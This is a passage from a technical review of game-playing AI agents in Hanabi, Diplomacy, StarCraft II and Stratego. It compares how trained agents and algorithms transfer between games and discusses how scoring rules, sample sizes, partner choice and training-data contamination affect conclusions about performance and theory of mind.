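A trained agent carries over if it can play another game without further training, and an algorithm does if it can train an agent for that game from scratch. Ideas carry over more loosely, because designers have to adapt them to each game. For example, a penalty for straying from human play appeared in AlphaStar, then in piKL for Diplomacy, and later in Hanabi.

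The table shows what designers built into the main agents. To play a new game, any of these agents would also need software for that game's rules, and all but the language model would have to train from scratch.

| Agent | Human games used | Hand-made inputs and actions | Assumption about other players | Search during play | What another game would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play (Hanabi) | None | Coded list of cards, tokens and hints; fixed list of moves | Partners trained the same way, but may label the colours differently | None | A list of the game's symmetries |
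| Off-Belief Learning (Hanabi) | None | Same as Other-Play | Everyone has so far followed the policy one level below | None | A simulator that can start from any position |
| Diplodocus (no-press Diplomacy) | About 46,000 | Board and recent orders; candidate sets of orders | Rivals stay near human habits, some more closely than others | Equilibrium search over the current turn | A new archive of human play |
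| Cicero (full-press Diplomacy) | 125,261, of which 40,408 include messages | Same as Diplodocus, plus conversations, planned orders for each message and message filters | Rivals follow a mix of human habit and self-interest | Search over the current turn, repeated after each message | An archive of negotiations, a formal way to write plans, and new filters |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 971,000 | List of units; actions split into parts; summaries of building order | Opponents use strategies like those in the league | None | New recordings, action format and strategy summaries |
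| Language model with a harness | None collected for the purpose | Description in words, often with a list of legal moves | Whatever the prompt says | None, apart from the model's own reasoning | A new harness |

AlphaStar needs human games mainly to find good strategies, while Diplodocus needs them to stay compatible with people. A better way to explore could therefore replace the human games in StarCraft II, but a Diplomacy agent could not use it to learn what its rivals expect.

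### One Hanabi agent for two to five players

Most learning agents for Hanabi could not handle a change in the number of players, because their networks' inputs and outputs depend on it. The standard software describes the position as a string of ones and zeros whose layout depends on the number of players. The network also has one output for each possible move. A two-player game needs 20 outputs: five cards to play, five to discard and ten hints. A five-player game needs 48, because a player holds only four cards but can give ten different hints to each of four partners.

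*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) accommodates different numbers of players by describing the game in words. Its agent, R3D2, reads a short text that lists the tokens, the stacks, the partners' hands, what the player knows about their own cards, and recent hints. Each extra player adds a few lines to the text and leaves the rest unchanged. Moves are also short phrases, such as "reveal blue 2", which tells player 2 which of their cards are blue.

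R3D2 estimates the value of each legal move by comparing the two texts. In its simplest form, the calculation is

Q(s, a) = f(s)ᵀ g(a),

where f(s) is a list of numbers that encodes the position and the earlier turns, and g(a) is a list of the same length that encodes the move. The network multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A hint to a fifth player is just one more phrase to encode, so the network needs no new output. The drawback is that it has to process every legal move separately.

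Both encoders start with two layers of TinyBERT, a small language model pretrained on general text. This pretraining made R3D2 learn much faster, but TinyBERT also had to keep learning during the Hanabi training. General knowledge of language was not enough at the time, as GPT-4 could not score above 3 or 4 points when Sudhakar and colleagues prompted it with the same kind of text.

R3D2 trains by ordinary self-play and Q-learning, with a million updates. Some versions trained only on games with one fixed number of players. Another, R3D2-M, trained on two-, three-, four- and five-player games at once, with the same training budget.

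To test transfer, Sudhakar and colleagues mixed agents trained with different numbers of players. In a four-player game, for example, agents trained with another number of players took one, two or three seats, and agents trained with four took the rest. The transferred agents cooperated well, and those from larger games generally did better than those from smaller ones. R3D2-M also learned to play competitively at every number of players. A comparison agent that took text as input but had a fixed list of outputs transferred less well, especially from larger games to smaller ones, so handling moves flexibly also helped.

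However, every mixed team included at least one agent that had practised with that number of players. The test shows that R3D2 can join such a team, but not that a team could play well if all its agents were new to that number.

R3D2 also cooperated well with agents from other training runs. With two players, its cross-play scores were about as high as its self-play scores, and with three to five players both scores stayed above 15 points. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text helps because changing only the colours in a position changes only a few words of its description. Another possible reason is that every run starts from the same TinyBERT, which may lead separate runs to the same conventions. This flexibility came with a slightly lower self-play score than specialised agents achieved.

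### Algorithms for many games

Two earlier projects each tried to play several games with one algorithm. Facebook AI's ReBeL (2020) learned two-player poker and liar's dice. DeepMind's Student of Games (2023) learned chess, Go, two-player poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a hidden fugitive. Neither project included Hanabi, Diplomacy or StarCraft II.

Both algorithms treat what everyone can infer as the position, which turns a game with hidden information into one that a program can search much like chess. In poker, this means a probability for every hand each player might hold, similar to the public belief that the Bayesian Action Decoder used in Hanabi. A program can list all 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, but Hanabi can have millions. Diplomacy hides no pieces, but with seven players ReBeL would lose the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games.

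Other researchers have sampled possible positions instead of listing them all. Li, Guei and colleagues (2026) did this in *MAPLE*, which adapts the search used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. They tested it on only two board games, in which players can't see each other's stones.

A simpler approach is to use the same standard training method for every game. Researchers long doubted that this would work in games with hidden information, because self-play can cycle through strategies without settling on one. They therefore developed special algorithms based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies the idea behind regret matching to every decision in a game. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested whether these algorithms were better than well-tuned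 policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

They measured exploitability, which is how much a perfectly prepared opponent would win on average when playing each seat half the time:

expl(π) = ½ [max_x J(x, π₂) − min_y J(π₁, y)].

Here J is the first player's average score, π₁ and π₂ are the agent's policies for the two seats, and x and y are the opponent's policies. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Choosing at random has an exploitability of 0, which makes it an equilibrium.

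The five test games were a version of liar's dice and four small board games in which players can't see each other's moves. Each has 6 million to 27 million situations in which a player may have to act. The games are large enough to challenge a learning agent but small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly, usually in 30 to 90 seconds.

One study compared three policy-gradient methods with four specialized algorithms. It tried 50 settings for each of the seven in every game, running each setting three times, then ran the best five settings ten more times. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. None of the specialized algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods. Two matched them or came close in some games, and the other two were mostly far behind.

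One of the policy-gradient methods, magnetic mirror descent, shows what these methods have in common. At each decision, it looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old).

The first term is the expected score. The second keeps the policy close to a reference policy ρ, usually one that chooses at random, and the third limits how far the policy can move in one step. PPO does much the same with an entropy bonus and a cap on each update. piKL also maximises the first two terms in Diplomacy, where the reference policy is a model of human play.

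Rudolph and colleagues think that policy-gradient methods looked weak in earlier studies partly because researchers had tuned them badly, with too little entropy regularisation. Forkel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cooperative games, though the regularisation helps there for a different reason. In competitive games it stops players from endlessly switching strategies to counter each other, whereas in Hanabi it stops them from settling on an arbitrary code.

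The best entropy coefficient doesn't carry over between games. Forkel and colleagues needed only 0.05 in two-player Hanabi, but in Overcooked, cross-play could still improve at 0.50. Earlier work on Overcooked had used 0.1 at most.

Rudolph and colleagues' evidence is strong for the five games they tested, but four of those games are closely related. They tested only one version of each special algorithm, and they tuned the rivals of the methods they expected to win. They published every run, their code and the tools for calculating exploitability so that others can check the results. All five games are two-player and zero-sum, so the results don't show how the algorithms would perform in games with alliances. The losing algorithms were designed for hidden-information games in general, and the study didn't compare PPO with an agent built for one game, such as AlphaStar.

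### Ataraxos: from Stratego to Hanabi

Four of these researchers also worked on Ataraxos, which takes the same approach to much larger games. Its main test was Stratego, a board game in which two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces, then try to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are, but usually learn what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many to list the way ReBeL lists poker hands.

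*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* describes how Ataraxos first learns through self-play, without human games. Early in training, it takes large steps and has a strong penalty for straying from random play. The step size and the penalty then shrink together. In Stratego, the penalty on its moves starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.003 after 10,000 rounds of training. If the penalty falls too fast, the agent becomes predictable and stops improving.

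A second network then learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from games that Ataraxos played against itself. Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from this belief network and plays out 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long. This gives an estimated value q(a) for every legal move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Ataraxos then chooses its move at random from the policy

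π(a) ∝ [exp(q(a)) · ρ(a)^α · π_net(a)^β]^(1/(α+β)),

where π_net is the policy it learned in training, ρ is the random reference policy, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02. This is one more step of magnetic mirror descent, applied only to the current decision. If α were zero, it would be the piKL rule with the agent's own policy in place of the human model.

Suppose the trained policy gives one move a 90% probability and another 10%, but the second move scores 0.05 higher in the play-outs. If the reference policy gives both moves equal probability, Ataraxos then chooses the second about 57% of the time.

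Search raised the agent's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the designers replaced the learned beliefs with beliefs that assume a random opponent, the rating was 2,148. When they removed the pull towards the trained policy, it dropped to 1,733, well below the rating without search. They explain that the search then exploits quirks of the agent's own play that other opponents don't share.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. This makes the result better evidence of robust play than AlphaStar's games against people who usually played it only once. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

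DeepMind's earlier Stratego agent, DeepNash, won 19 games and lost 9 in a demonstration at the 2023 championship. The Ataraxos team estimates that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train at 2025 prices, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos. The two agents never played each other because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

The team then applied the same design to Barrage Stratego, dou dizhu and Hanabi. In Barrage Stratego, each player has only 8 pieces. Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player competes against two others, who have to cooperate without talking.

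| Game | Parts made for the game | Play-outs per decision | Training on graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Separate networks for arranging and moving pieces; more than 400 hand-made input grids | 1,000, each 40 moves long | 16 for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Barrage Stratego | A smaller network for moves; new settings | 1,024, each 10 moves long | 4 for 12 days, then 1 for two days |
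| Hanabi | Network designs from earlier Hanabi research; separate training for each number of players | 10,000, to the end of the game | 1 for two days, then 1 for a day |
| Dou dizhu | Moves built up in steps, with a search at each step | 200, to the end of the game | 4 for two days, then 4 for eight hours |

Ataraxos played four 50-game Barrage series against three of the four top-ranked players and won them all. It also beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu. In Hanabi, when every player used search, it averaged 24.65 points with two players, 24.86 with three, 24.85 with four and 24.41 with five. Search raised the share of perfect five-player games from 27% to 58%.

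When two players searched independently with SPARTA, they could lower their score, whereas scores with Ataraxos rose with each additional player who searched. Ataraxos probably avoids the problem because its search imitates a training step, and all the players change their policies together in training.

The algorithm clearly carried over from Stratego to Hanabi, but much of what was built around it did not. The input grids for Stratego record which pieces have threatened, evaded or protected others, which is of no use in Hanabi. The team also wrote a Stratego simulator that can update millions of boards per second. The schedule for randomness changed too, with the entropy coefficient falling only from about 0.037 to 0.030 over the whole of the Hanabi schedule.

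Building in knowledge of a game can still help. Fan and Farina's network, which has separate records for each colour and rank, has since scored higher at every number of players without any search. The hand-written hat code also scores higher in five-player games.

The Hanabi scores also come only from teams made up of copies of the same agent, and the designers did not try the method on Diplomacy or StarCraft II. Both would probably be harder for it. In Diplomacy, better beliefs about hidden pieces would not solve DORA's trouble with human-like players. StarCraft II gives a player little time to search between actions, and the designers expect the method to work where people can build a fast, accurate simulator.

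### How separate the solutions are

The agents trained for these games do not carry over from one game to another. Diplodocus cannot play Hanabi, and R3D2's main advance was handling more players within Hanabi. The algorithms carry over much better. The same basic method of self-play, controlled randomness and limited updates now works in cooperative games, two-player contests and a contest between teams. Diplodocus also fits this pattern, except that its reference policy comes from people. The policy an agent should stay close to depends on who else is playing, and no algorithm has yet worked out that policy for Diplomacy from the rules.

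The general language models of 2026 are the clearest exception among trained agents, since one network can play all these games. But they have not made specialised agents obsolete. They play Brood War like beginners when they choose each move themselves, and in Hanabi the models of 2025 scored well below agents trained for the game. Apart from the small model trained on Hanabi, there is little evidence that practice at one game helps a model with another.

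The same models do much better when they write a program for the game, as in the Hanabi study by Chirra and colleagues and in StarSkirmish Bench. Such a program is as narrow as AlphaStar, so each new game needs its own. But a coding agent wrote each of these programs in an hour or two, so that narrowness is a much smaller obstacle than it was when each game took a research team.

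## What a score in these games shows

The same Hanabi game can get different scores in different studies, because researchers score lost games differently. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Bard and colleagues follow that rule but note that in much of the earlier research, such teams kept the points they had made.

### Zero or the points already made

Suppose a Hanabi team plays ten games, finishing eight with 18 points each and losing its last life in the other two with 12 points on the stacks. The average is (8 × 18 + 2 × 12) / 10 = 16.8 if lost games keep their points, and 14.4 if they count as 0. Counting them as 0 also raises the standard error of the average from 0.8 to 2.4 points. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves an average from its long-run value.

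The rule can also change which move is best. Suppose it is the last turn of the game, the team has 15 points and one life left, and the player holds a card that is playable with probability p. If lost games keep their points, a failed play loses no points, so the player should try the card however small p is. Under the zero rule, playing it earns 16p points on average, which is more than the 15 the team already has only if p is above about 94%. Ramesh and colleagues let lost teams keep their points. They told the models when the final round had begun, partly to encourage the last player to take risks, which could be bad advice under the zero rule.

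Whether a lost Hanabi game counts as 0 or keeps its points makes little difference to the average scores of agents that rarely lose, such as the Bayesian Action Decoder, but it can make a large difference for weaker players. Chirra and colleagues count lost games as 0, and programs written by one of their models averaged 21.93 with two players. The best two-player average that Ramesh and colleagues reported was 17.5. The scoring rules can't explain this lead, because keeping the points from lost games could only have raised the programs' average.

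### DeepSeek R1: 6 points or 14

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on planning puzzles, board games, Hanabi and Diplomacy. DeepSeek R1 averaged 6.0 points in the benchmark's two-player Hanabi games. Ramesh and colleagues later got 14.2 from the same model with their simplest prompt.

The scoring rule probably isn't the reason, since Ramesh and colleagues describe both studies as keeping the points from lost games. The SPIN-Bench prompt doesn't seem worse either. In the side experiment, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.5 with that prompt and 12.2 with the simplest one, but that experiment used a different model and more players.

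Ramesh and colleagues blame unstable testing and point out that SPIN-Bench does not report how many games each model played or with which shuffles. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that R1's results were erratic but attribute this to weak strategic reasoning. R1 scored 6.0 with two players, 16.0 with three, 11.3 with four and 13.0 with five.

The published averages suggest how many games each model played. For the other eight models, all 32 averages are multiples of 0.2, as five games each would produce. R1's are three whole numbers and 11.3, which would fit three games each. With only three games, two early losses can produce a very low average. Scores of 14, 2 and 2, for example, average 6. Even over ten games, Ramesh and colleagues found that one early loss with 3 points lowered an average from 13.2 to 12.2. Luck in a very small sample is therefore the most likely explanation, though nobody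 has confirmed it.

Luck can't explain a third result for R1. Liang and colleagues ran 30 to 50 five-player Hanabi games per model. R1 averaged 7.5 points, with every game between 6 and 9, and its games lasted 26 rounds on average. A five-player game that reaches the end of the deck takes at least 35 turns, because players need 30 to draw the remaining cards and five for the last round. If a "round" is one player's turn, most of these games must have stopped early, either because the team lost its lives or the software ended them.

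### How many games a comparison needs

In Diplomacy, seven equally strong players would each win one game in seven if every game had a winner. Over n games, the standard error of a player's win rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n), with p = 1/7.

The standard error of the win rate is about 8 percentage points for 20 games and 5.5 for 40. Luck alone moves a result by more than two standard errors only about 5% of the time, so an agent would have to win about 30% of 20 games, or 25% of 40, for the result to be reasonable evidence that it is better than its opponents. Even then, an average player would win six or more games out of 20 about one time in 18.

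Comparing two agents takes more games because both results are uncertain. If each plays 20 games, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so only a gap of around 22 points would be hard to explain by chance. With 40 games each, the gap would have to be about 16 points.

Most Diplomacy studies report average scores instead of win rates. Average scores vary less because players share the points in a draw. The table applies the same reasoning to results from earlier sections. The standard error for Cicero assumes that its scores varied as much from game to game as Diplodocus's did.

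| Comparison | Games | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot and an equal share | 116 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| Cicero and an equal share | 40 | 11.5 | about 4.5 |
| Diplodocus-High and DORA, with human players | 50 each | 14 | 5 |
| Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, with human players | 50 each | 1 | about 6 |
| Devstral-Small's win rate with and without aggressive instructions | 10 each | 60 | about 17 |

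Every difference is more than twice its standard error except the one between the two versions of Diplodocus. Detecting a true difference of one point between them would take about 6,400 games with each version, which is impractical with human players. Ten games each were enough for Devstral-Small because the effect was so large.

The Diplomacy results in SPIN-Bench are based on much less evidence. For each set-up, Yao and colleagues ran one game with negotiation and one without. In the set-up with four models, OpenAI's o1 played Russia and finished with 17 centres without negotiation and 10 with it. They concluded that social interaction can disrupt a strong model's planning. But one game of each kind is too few to distinguish such an effect from luck, and o1's attacks succeeded more often in the game with negotiation (83%) than in the one without (44%).

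### What partners and opponents decide

Playing more games doesn't correct a score for unrepresentative opponents. Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Against eight programs that always play scissors and two that always play paper, it averages 0.6. Against two that always play scissors and eight that always play paper, it averages −0.6. Both averages are correct, but neither measures the program's strength in general.

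Hanabi scores depend on partners in the same way. Agents that score nearly perfectly with other runs of their own algorithm can average below 5 with a bot that follows human conventions. Researchers often build a varied set of test partners by changing the algorithm, the network or the amount of training. Chirra and colleagues object that variety alone doesn't make these partners similar to the ones an agent will meet in practice. For partners from outside their experiment, they therefore used only bots based on human play or human conventions.

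Whether a model plays at "human level" depends on which people researchers compare it with. Yao and colleagues collected 54,977 Hanabi games logged on the website BoardGameGeek and found that no model reached even the first quartile, the score that separates the lowest quarter of games from the rest. Ramesh and colleagues used newer models and 80,699 games from the same site, and found that the best models reached it. A model that averages 17 points in two-player games would be slightly above the average on Board Game Arena but six points below the average on Hanab Live.

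The setting matters for people too. Hu and colleagues (2022) found that human experts scored lower with strangers than the AI agents did. But they note that the standard two-player game is not especially popular among advanced players, many of whom mostly play with people they know and discuss their strategies afterwards. The experiment is good evidence of how experts do with strangers but provides little evidence of how well they play with their usual partners.

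### Separate runs and separate programs

Researchers usually test zero-shot coordination by pairing separate runs of one program, because having several teams write the same algorithm from scratch would cost too much. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this shortcut is misleading.

Researchers created 22 variants of one Other-Play program for Yokai, a cooperative game with face-down cards. The variants differed in details that independent programmers might choose differently, such as the type and depth of the network, its starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and the entropy coefficient. The researchers trained each variant eight times, producing 176 policies, and discarded 11 variants that averaged below 5 points in self-play.

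Agents from the 11 remaining variants averaged 4.89 points (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) with partners from other runs of the same variant and 4.85 points (4.75 to 4.94) with partners from different variants. The study found no sign of a gap, though it could have missed one of a few tenths of a point.

When calculating these intervals, Wolski and colleagues also avoided the common mistake of treating every pair of runs as a separate result. They used each run in only one pairing per comparison. Eight runs can form 28 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each run appears in seven of them. In one variant, three of the eight runs were noticeably weak, and 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one of those three. Treating all 28 pairs as independent would make the average look much more reliable than it is.

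The result supports the usual test for Other-Play in Yokai, but the researchers had enough computing power to test only one game, one coordination method and one underlying training algorithm. It may not hold for ordinary PPO in Hanabi, where changing one training setting lowered cross-play from over 24 points to about 16. One team also built the 22 variants from a single program, so the experiment could not reproduce the different ways independent teams might interpret an algorithm's description.

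### From a high score to theory of mind

A high score in Hanabi doesn't show that a program uses theory of mind, even though Bard and colleagues proposed the game partly because people seem to use it when they play. A fixed code like the hat-guessing strategy can score more than 24 points, and so can agents that rely on private signals. The table lists some strategies that could produce a high score, with tests that might detect them.

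| Strategy | Why it can score well | Revealing test |
|---|---|---|
| Hat code | Every partner knows the formula | A partner who doesn't know it |
| Private signal learned in training | The partner learned the same signal | A partner from another run, or one whose colours are relabelled |
| Conventions learned from a guide | The partner follows the same guide | A partner with other conventions, or a game with new rules |
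| Copying common human moves | Most positions resemble ones in the training games | Positions that people rarely reach |

Failing one of these tests does not prove that a player can't reason about others. Human experts also score badly with beginners who don't know their conventions. A fairer test would let the player see the partner's first few responses, then check whether the player interprets hints differently. But a simple rule can also produce this change, as in the program by Claude Fable 5.1 that gives hints less weight after each failed play.

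A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks theory of mind. Ramesh and colleagues saw models play a green 5 onto a green stack that had only reached 2, expecting to gain three points. These models had misunderstood the rules, so one can infer little from their scores about how they would interpret a partner's intentions.

Changing the wording of a game without changing its payoffs can show whether a model's choices depend on reasoning about its partner or on associations with words. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" in the cat-and-dog game with a red and a blue light, GPT models more often made the safe choice of revealing the pet. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, which had almost always revealed it, did so less often. Qwen3-14B made the safe choice even less often when the researchers translated the game into German.

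Programs written by language models often chose a code by alphabetical order, which can also change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog", but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). Hayler and colleagues caution that their results don't distinguish poor reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that the players have no shared convention. Relying on word meanings can be sensible, though. In another of their games, where a hint's features relate it to the right card, models that chose each move themselves did about as well as people and used the same strategies.

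### Predicting a partner and acting on it

Researchers can also ask a model what its partner knows or intends. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising theory-of-mind tests for language models, distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, which is answering such questions correctly, from "functional" theory of mind, which is acting well with a particular partner. The paper found that in simple games with very simple partners, models could be good at the first and poor at the second. For example, a model might correctly predict that its opponent will play rock again and still not play paper.

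Liang and colleagues measured how well models work out a partner's reasons for a hint in Hanabi and how well they predict a partner's interpretation of one. They correlated each ability with game scores, but across only 14 models. The 95% intervals for the correlations run from about 0.4 to 0.9 for working out reasons and from about 0.1 to 0.85 for predicting interpretations, so the data can't show which ability matters more. The players in each game were also copies of one model, and two copies may give the same reason for a hint because they tend to write the same things, even if neither reasons about the other.

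### What a model may have read

*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that passing a test does not necessarily show theory of mind, because a model may have seen the questions in training. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on questions that researchers had kept out of the training data. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

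A model can't memorise the solution to every shuffle in Hanabi, but its training data may have included strategy guides. Ramesh and colleagues argue that their models weren't simply recalling solutions, because the reasoning models scored reasonably well with different numbers of players and a minimal prompt. This is fair evidence against memorised games, but the models could still have relied on memorised advice, which applies to any shuffle. The results suggest that such advice matters, since Mistral Medium 3 played poorly with the minimal prompt and improved considerably when given strategy tips. The researchers took this as a sign that its training had taught it little about Hanabi.

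Prior knowledge of a game's conventions can also cause mistakes. Hayler and colleagues trace many misunderstandings in their reduced version of Hanabi to the "Good Touch Principle", an H-group convention that only the player receiving the hint followed. Chirra and colleagues, whose models had already learned the H-group conventions well, write that they can't tell from their study how much of the models' success at coordination comes from this knowledge.
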